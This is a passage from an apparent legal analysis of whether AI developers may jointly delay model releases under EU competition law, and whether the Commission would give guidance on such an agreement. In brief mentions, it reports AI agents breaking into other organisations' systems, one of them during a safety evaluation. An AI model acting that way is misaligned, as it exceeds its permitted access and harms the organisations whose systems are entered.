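These cases look attractive to AI developers because preventing a catastrophe is at least as important as keeping swimming competitions fair. The developers also would not have to show that safety benefits their customers. Before December 2023, they could have argued that the exception covered any proportionate agreement with a legitimate public aim.

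On 21 December 2023 the Court narrowed this argument in three sports cases, holding that the *Wouters* exception is not available for restrictions by object. Companies whose agreement is a restriction by object can rely only on Article 101(3). *European Superleague* was about the power of FIFA and UEFA to block a rival football competition, *International Skating Union* about rules that threatened skaters with bans for competing in unauthorised events, and *Royal Antwerp* about quotas for locally trained footballers. A month later, the Court applied the same limit outside sport, in a case on minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar.

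The *Wouters* exception is therefore available only if the release agreement restricts competition by effect rather than by object. The developers would then have to show that they pursue a legitimate aim in the public interest, that the agreement is genuinely necessary for it, and that its restrictions are proportionate and do not eliminate all competition.

Even then, the Court has described the exception mainly with bodies in mind that make rules for a whole profession or sport, such as bar associations and sports federations, and three competitors are not much like them. An open standards organisation that has independent members and publishes its reasons would have a better claim to the exception than three companies with a contract. SAFA, the planned standards authority, could become such a body if its founders open it to outsiders.

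### Applying the four conditions

Any agreement can in principle be lawful under Article 101(3), even a restriction by object. The American rule against plain output restrictions has no such exception. The prospects are worse in American law because the Supreme Court refused in 1978 to consider engineers' argument that price competition would endanger public safety. Felstead expects American courts to remain unsympathetic to the idea that competition itself is too dangerous for an industry.

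#### A real improvement

The first condition requires an improvement in products or technical progress. A model that is harder to misuse is a better product, so greater safety readily counts as an improvement. The developers would have to show with convincing evidence that the improvement is sufficiently likely, but not that it is certain. This is difficult when the improvement is a lower risk of a disaster that has not happened. Test results from actual models would help more than general forecasts.

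The release agreement also fits poorly with Amodei's reasons for pacing. AI speeds up AI research inside the companies before any release, and the model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety evaluation. An agreement that only delays sales would not prevent either. It would reduce other dangers, such as criminals using a new model for cyberattacks, and might indirectly reduce the pressure to rush. To address the internal dangers, the developers would have to restrict training or internal use, which would limit technical development even more.

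#### A fair share for consumers

The second condition is probably the most interesting legally, because much of the benefit would go to people who buy nothing from the three developers. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack may harm a hospital that has never used AI.

The Commission once readily accepted such benefits. In 1999 it exempted an agreement among manufacturers with over 90% of the European market to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. It estimated the environmental benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of more efficient machines. It said these benefits would have given consumers a fair share even if individual buyers had gained nothing, though buyers also saved on electricity.

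The 2023 Horizontal Guidelines are stricter. Under their overlap test, which the Commission later used for Article 102, the customers' own share of the benefit must make up for their loss. The test follows the Court's reasoning in *MasterCard* (2014) that companies cannot justify harm to one group of consumers solely by pointing to benefits for another.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay costs customers €600 million because they have to use older models. The delay also reduces the chance of an accident that would cost society €200 billion by half a percentage point, so its expected benefit to society is €1 billion, which exceeds the cost. But if customers would have borne 40% of the damage, their share of the benefit is only €400 million. That is less than the delay costs them, so the agreement fails the condition. It would pass if the delay cost them €300 million.

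Developers have a decent argument that the overlap is large. Businesses and households use AI in many products, often without dealing with its developer, and the term "consumers" includes indirect customers. A failure of the internet would hurt almost all of them. But developers would still need defensible figures for the size and probability of the accident. In the washing machine case, the Commission could calculate the electricity saved from known properties of the machines. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe that way, and experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten could get opposite results from the same formula.

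#### Whether the agreement is indispensable

The developers must show that they could not achieve the benefit in a less restrictive way. Their best argument is that they are racing each other. A company that waits alone may lose customers and investors to one that does not, and the dangerous capability reaches the market anyway. Felstead quotes Anthropic's admission that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else.

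The companies' behaviour weakens this argument. Anthropic gave evaluators access and adopted a speed limit without waiting for the others. An authority would ask why each company could not also make its own releases depend on the evaluators' approval. The reason may be that a 14-day limit is far less of a burden than a delay of several months, but the developers would need evidence of this, such as internal plans that changed because of a rival's launch.

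Public law is another alternative. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, as Constantin notes. The Commission has also been able to enforce them since August 2026, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it can stop a dangerous release itself, three companies have less reason to do so by contract. The companies could reply that the authorities act too slowly, or lack the expertise to act before release, but the Commission might be reluctant to accept that criticism of how its own powers work.

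The details of the agreement must also be indispensable. Evaluators could tell the other developers only whether a model has passed or failed, and not disclose its features or planned release date. If the restriction expired after, say, six months, the parties would have to check whether they still need it. It would be hard to justify a capability level that covers harmless models, or a list of safeguards that only the three developers can afford.

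#### Enough competition left

A larger combined market share makes the first condition easier to meet and the fourth harder. If the three developers have 90% of the market, their agreement keeps most dangerous models away from customers but leaves little competition between the most capable ones. If they have 30%, plenty of competition remains, but customers can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. The developers would have to argue that their share is large enough to improve safety and small enough to preserve competition.

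The washing machine decision suggests how such an agreement might be allowed. Although the agreement in that case covered nearly the whole market, the manufacturers still competed on price, brand and other features. AI developers could likewise compete on price, speed and reliability, and with any model below the agreed capability level. But capability is a major reason for choosing one model over another, so the agreement would remove the competition that matters most to some customers.

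Under the Horizontal Guidelines, companies may eliminate competition for a limited time if this does not affect how competition develops afterwards. That is easier to show for a three-month delay than for repeated delays that continue until evaluators are satisfied. But in AI, even a few months can determine who leads, and all three companies would know what their rivals were waiting to release.

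The release agreement could meet all four conditions in an unusually clear case, where testing has shown a serious danger, the delay is short and no authority can act in time. A standing agreement covering every future model would probably fail the indispensability condition, even if the developers could prove the benefit.

### Whether the question is new

To satisfy the novelty test, the developers could argue that neither the EU courts nor the Commission has dealt with competitors that withhold their own products to prevent a catastrophe. The beef processors wanted to reduce overcapacity, the carmakers had no public purpose, and the washing machine manufacturers addressed a small, measurable harm. No source explains how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a certain but modest loss.

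Experts also disagree about how much cooperation the law allows, at least in the United States. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks AI companies can do more together under existing American rules than the debate about a waiver suggests. Felstead is more pessimistic about a pause. Their disagreement does not count under the EU's novelty test, but it shows that the answer is not obvious to specialists.

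The argument against novelty is that each step of the legal analysis is already familiar. Article 101(1)(b) expressly covers agreements that limit production or technical development. Under *BIDS*, good motives are irrelevant at that stage. The 2023 judgments rule out the *Wouters* exception for restrictions by object, and the Guidelines explain how to count benefits to outsiders. On this view, existing law already answers the developers' question, and the answer is unfavourable to them.

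The EU courts have also considered a safety argument before. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns had refused to supply customers who wanted to use other companies' nails, and claimed that those nails were dangerous. The General Court replied that authorities existed to enforce product safety laws, and that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considered dangerous. The case shows fairly clearly that the courts prefer public authorities to private companies for policing safety. But it is only a partial guide, because it arose under Article 102 and Hilti was acting against its rivals' products, whereas AI developers would hold back their own.

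The Commission's leadership seems to favour competition as well. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports this view, along with the EU official's concern about the need to regulate AI companies. A speech or interview of this kind does not count as public guidance under the novelty test, but it suggests what sort of answer to expect from the Commission.

The question is harder to call novel if the developers simply ask whether they may agree to slow down. Under existing law, such an agreement is presumed to be prohibited and the developers must prove the four conditions for an exemption, which gives them a clear enough starting point. Uncertainty about the size of AI risk does not change that, because the size of the risk is mostly a question of fact.

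The three companies would do better to ask a narrower legal question. They could ask whether preventing severe harm from AI counts as a sustainability aim under the Guidelines. If it does, an authority may have to examine the effects of their agreement before condemning it. They could also ask whether a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe can be a benefit to consumers under Article 101(3), and what evidence would be enough. Neither the Guidelines nor the case law clearly answers these questions, and the answers would matter well beyond the three companies.

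## Whether the Commission would answer an AI safety request

If the three developers raised a new legal question, they would meet only the first of the Commission's conditions. To obtain a letter about their release agreement, they would also have to show that a public answer is worth giving and that their plan is far enough along. Even if there were no other obstacle, the Commission could refuse because of its enforcement priorities.

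No AI developer is known to have asked for a letter. On 12 September 2026, Constantin wrote in The Next Web that nobody had asked the Commission for clearance, and no request has become public since. AI companies instead asked the US Congress and American regulators for an antitrust exemption. The Commission publishes its letters but not the requests it receives, so some companies may have approached DG Competition in confidence.

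### What Europe can offer instead of a waiver

In the same article, Constantin argued that "Europe has no waiver to grant" because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Constantin is right about exemptions. The nearest formal instrument is a finding under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, which the Commission has apparently never used.

The claim is incomplete because it leaves out guidance letters. Constantin added that Brussels had not granted "that kind of clearance" since 2004, but in July 2025 the Commission gave favourable written answers to a port operator and four German companies. AI developers with such a letter could still lose in a national court, but they would have the Commission's reasoning and its conditional promise not to fine them.

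Constantin also wrote that the only "soft safe harbour" for competitors' standards since 2004 covers sustainability. Companies that meet the conditions of a soft safe harbour can normally expect no objection. But the Commission's four general conditions for standards work in much the same way, and they cover standards on any subject, including AI tests. Developers probably need neither a waiver nor a letter for ordinary talks about common tests.

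### The interest test

The Commission must next consider whether a public answer would add to legal certainty. The 2022 Notice gives four factors for deciding this, and one can be enough. The developers have good arguments on at least two.

Economic importance is the easiest factor to satisfy, because the release agreement would affect most European sales of the most capable AI models, which businesses and households use for many purposes. The factor concerns only the importance of the product, so the developers could satisfy it even if the Commission expected the agreement to harm their customers.

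The second factor is whether the agreement's aims are relevant to the Commission's priorities or the interest of the Union. In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave the developers strong evidence of this relevance. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes the address as an outline of the Commission's priorities for the coming year.

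In *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that von der Leyen promised a discussion with the major AI companies on "how public authorities can support the industry's efforts to pace the frontier". She reasoned that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down, the EU should think so too. She did not give a date or name the companies.

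This seems to be the closest the Commission has come to a public statement on AI safety cooperation, but it expresses political support rather than a view on Article 101. Public authorities could support pacing through legislation or their own tests without approving any agreement between competitors. Von der Leyen also referred to "self-recursive models", presumably models that help to improve themselves, whereas the release agreement restricts sales and does not limit research inside the companies. This mismatch probably would not matter much, because the Commission accepted a looser link between the carmakers' licensing group and its climate goals.

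The developers spend heavily, but the Commission counts only investments linked to the agreement, which weakens their case on investment. Suppose a developer spends €5 billion on a data centre and €20 million on the evaluators and monitoring that the release agreement requires. Only the €20 million clearly counts. The developer could argue that the data centre is also linked, since the agreement may delay income from models trained there. But it would have built the data centre without the agreement, whereas the port operators planned to buy their vehicles through their agreement.

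The last factor is how far the agreement matches a practice that is, or is likely to become, more widespread in the EU. Several heads of AI companies supported pacing in September, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. He argued that competition already gives developers a reason to build safely, and *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also cited liability. Few companies make models capable enough for the release agreement to cover, and at least one likely candidate does not want to join. A lighter scheme, such as one for sharing warnings, could spread to many smaller developers, so it would do better on this factor.

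Overall, the release agreement would probably pass the interest test on its economic importance and its relevance to the Commission's priorities.

### What the competition commissioner said

The day after von der Leyen's address, Teresa Ribera, the Commission executive vice-president responsible for competition, spoke at Fordham's annual conference in New York. Her speech, "Building a democratic, competitive and sustainable future for artificial intelligence", had a different emphasis from von der Leyen's.

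Law360 summed up Ribera's message in its headline as the view that AI competition mitigates risk. In an extract published by the European Commission, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". She said she had focused during her term on stopping large technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain control of AI markets.

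That focus concerns dominant companies, which raise a different problem from a safety agreement between rivals. But if competition reduces the risks of AI, an agreement that suspends some competition could increase them, and the developers would have to explain why their agreement is different. Law360 reports that a senior American official was more open the same day, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

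Ribera's other statements and actions in 2026 support the same conclusion. In June she said that economic, technological and informational power was increasingly in the same few hands and that AI was accelerating the trend (MLex, 2026). That month she also spoke about the interim measures the Commission imposed on Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI services (European Commission, *Speeches by Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera*). Three days before the Fordham speech, she said the EU had to keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they caused conflict with other countries (RTP, *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA*, 2026).

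### Enforcement priorities

These statements matter because, under point 6 of the Notice, the Commission may give guidance only if doing so is compatible with its enforcement priorities. Keeping AI markets open is one of those priorities. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators in both the EU and the United States are investigating whether companies could monopolise key parts of the AI industry. The officials who know these markets best are probably busy with those investigations.

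A favourable letter could conflict with the Commission's efforts to prevent power from concentrating in a few companies, because it would let the three leading developers sell their existing models for longer with the Commission's approval. An unfavourable letter would avoid this conflict and might discourage similar plans, but the developers could withdraw their request before the Commission published it.

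There are also reasons to think the Commission would engage. According to a commentary on Mondaq, Ribera stressed the importance of "soft" enforcement, including regulatory dialogue, in September 2025. Guidance letters fit that approach quite well. Anthony Whelan, who now heads DG Competition, previously advised von der Leyen on competition and digital policy, so he should understand her interest in pacing.

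The harder problem is that the developers would be asking DG Competition to make the kind of trade-off Ribera wants to leave to parliaments. To approve the release agreement, the Commission would have to accept that customers should wait for better products in return for a smaller chance of disaster. In Berlin in March 2026, Ribera said that competition enforcement could complement political priorities, but that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs".

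Under point 21, the Commission can limit its letter to some of the questions in the request, rather than approving the whole agreement or refusing to answer. It could explain how to count a small reduction in a very large risk under Article 101(3), and leave the developers to work out whether their own agreement meets that article's conditions. If the Commission wrote any letter about the release agreement, it would most likely be of this kind.

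### Whether the plan is far enough along

The Commission will not answer hypothetical questions, and planning must have reached "a sufficiently advanced stage". Public support for pacing is far from that stage. SAFA, the planned standards authority, is a more concrete project, but in the autumn its founders had still not settled basic points such as membership.

For the release agreement, the developers would need a draft contract. It should specify the capability level, the test that measures it and the safeguards a model must have. It should also name the evaluators, limit what each company learns about the others' results, and specify when the restriction ends. The companies do not have to sign the contract or carry it out before asking the Commission. The Commission answered the German carmakers about a licensing group that, according to BMW, never began its work.

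The Commission could find the request hard to assess if the contract sets a capability level that no existing model comes close to. The developers' question would not be entirely hypothetical, because the contract would bind them from the day they signed. But nobody could yet say which company it would delay, for how long, or what its rivals would be selling by then. A level that one developer's model had already reached in testing would be much easier to assess.

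### The American lawsuit and the AI Office's inquiries

Neither of the two best-known legal proceedings about these companies prevents them from asking for guidance. The first is *Buist v. Anthropic*, the consumer lawsuit of 18 September 2026 over the alleged slowdown agreement. It is before the federal court for the Northern District of California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). The plaintiffs also want to represent other subscribers, but the court had not certified a class by 3 October (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026).

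Point 8 of the Notice lists only proceedings before the European Commission, the EU courts, or a member state's court or competition authority, so an American case is not an obstacle to a guidance letter.

The plaintiffs in *Buist* also rely on American law, and they are suing over an agreement that they say already exists. The request would concern a written agreement that the companies have not yet made. The companies could therefore truthfully declare that no court or authority in a member state was dealing with that agreement. If a consumer group sued over the release agreement itself in Amsterdam, the Commission would normally refuse to consider the request.

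The AI Office's inquiries are closer to a listed obstacle because the office is part of the Commission. In October, the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. The requests concern matters such as security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

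OpenAI and Anthropic are among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission is investigating both after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). These inquiries concern what each company did with its own models, not an agreement between the companies, so they should not block a request about such an agreement.

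### What the developers would have to disclose

*Buist* could still affect what the companies are willing to write in a request. A good request would explain how the three developers came to consider a joint delay, what each would otherwise have released and why none of them would wait alone. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so the plaintiffs could ask the court for the request and its drafts. Stan reports that they built their complaint from public statements, so the request might give them their first internal evidence.

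The companies' lawyers would want to leave such details out. But the Commission would not process an incomplete request, and a materially inaccurate one would make the letter inoperative. A company that omitted the details to protect itself in California could therefore lose the letter's protection in Europe. If the future agreement is separate from the September statements, it would be safer to describe only that agreement and state that it is separate.

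The decision to ask for guidance should cause less difficulty. The plaintiffs say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or other agencies to develop regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Asking the Commission about a private agreement is somewhat different, but it is more open than coordinating in secret.

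The AI Office's inquiries put OpenAI and Anthropic in a difficult position. Under the AI Act, each has to show that it is adequately managing the risks of its own models. To justify the release agreement under Article 101(3), each would have to show that no company can manage the danger well enough alone, because competition pushes companies to release too early. Both claims can be true, but a carelessly drafted competition request could amount to an admission that a company's own safety measures were failing.

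The two files would also overlap, since security, monitoring and outside evaluation are central to the release agreement. The Notice allows information from a request to be used in competition proceedings and does not mention the AI Act. Even if DG Competition did not share its file, the AI Office could ask the companies directly for many of the same facts, so they should assume that officials will compare their answers.

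According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts pre-release testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the developers have a better argument that public law leaves a gap for their agreement to fill. But making that argument in a request for voluntary guidance would be awkward, because they would have to tell the Commission that one of its first investigations under the Act may lack a legal basis.

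### Publication and delay

The published version of the letter would leave out business secrets, but the Commission does not mention security risks in the Notice. A description of the safeguards a model can defeat may not be a business secret in the ordinary sense, but attackers could use it. DG Competition would probably agree to remove such details, and the companies should settle this in the confidential talks before filing. They should also leave out of their request any technical details that the legal question does not require, since the Commission may share the file with national authorities.

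The delay may be a bigger problem for the developers. If the Commission took seven months, as it did for the letters of July 2025, developers who filed in early January 2027 would get an answer in August, near the end of the period in which Amodei feared a major attack by AI agents. If they started cooperating right away, they would have no letter to rely on for the first seven months.

The Commission can move faster when it wants the cooperation to happen. It answered Medicines for Europe in two days in 2020, after its officials had called on manufacturers to work together. Von der Leyen's planned discussion with AI companies could also lead to a faster answer if the Commission used it to ask for a specific kind of cooperation. General encouragement to slow down would help much less, because DG Competition would still have to find out what the companies intended to do.

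### A narrow request that could succeed

Three developers and an independent evaluator draft a warning scheme. When the evaluator finds that an unreleased model can break into well-protected computer networks without human help, it warns every member. The warning describes the ability in enough detail for members to test their own models and defend their systems, but leaves out the developer's name and the model's price and release date. Any company whose models reach a published capability level can join. Each member decides for itself how to respond to a warning, and the scheme ends after two years.

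The developers ask whether such a warning restricts competition by object because it reveals a characteristic of a future product. They attach the draft contract and a sample warning.

This request would serve the aim von der Leyen supported, and other developers could copy the scheme. It would also fit the Commission's enforcement priorities better than the release agreement, since nobody promises to delay anything and smaller competitors can take part.

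The outcome would depend on the novelty test. The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines already explain how an independent body can remove sensitive information, and the Commission could tell the developers to follow that advice. The developers would have to show, preferably with a past incident, that the information other companies need is also what reveals the future product. They would also have to explain why a report to the AI Office would not protect the other companies in time. If they could do both, the Commission would have a new question to answer and little reason to decline.

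### A broad request that would probably fail

The same three companies ask whether leading AI developers may coordinate the pace of development until their systems are safe. They attach public statements by their chief executives and several studies of catastrophic risk, but no draft agreement.

This request might do even better on the interest test, because it concerns the whole industry and repeats von der Leyen's language. But it would fail under point 9 of the Notice, because it specifies no capability level, evaluators or time limit. The Commission would have no agreement to assess, only a hypothetical question about a policy.

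The companies could fix that problem by adding the missing terms. The Commission's decision whether to answer would then depend on its enforcement priorities. A short delay for one model that had failed a test would be much easier to reconcile with those priorities than a standing limit on every future model.
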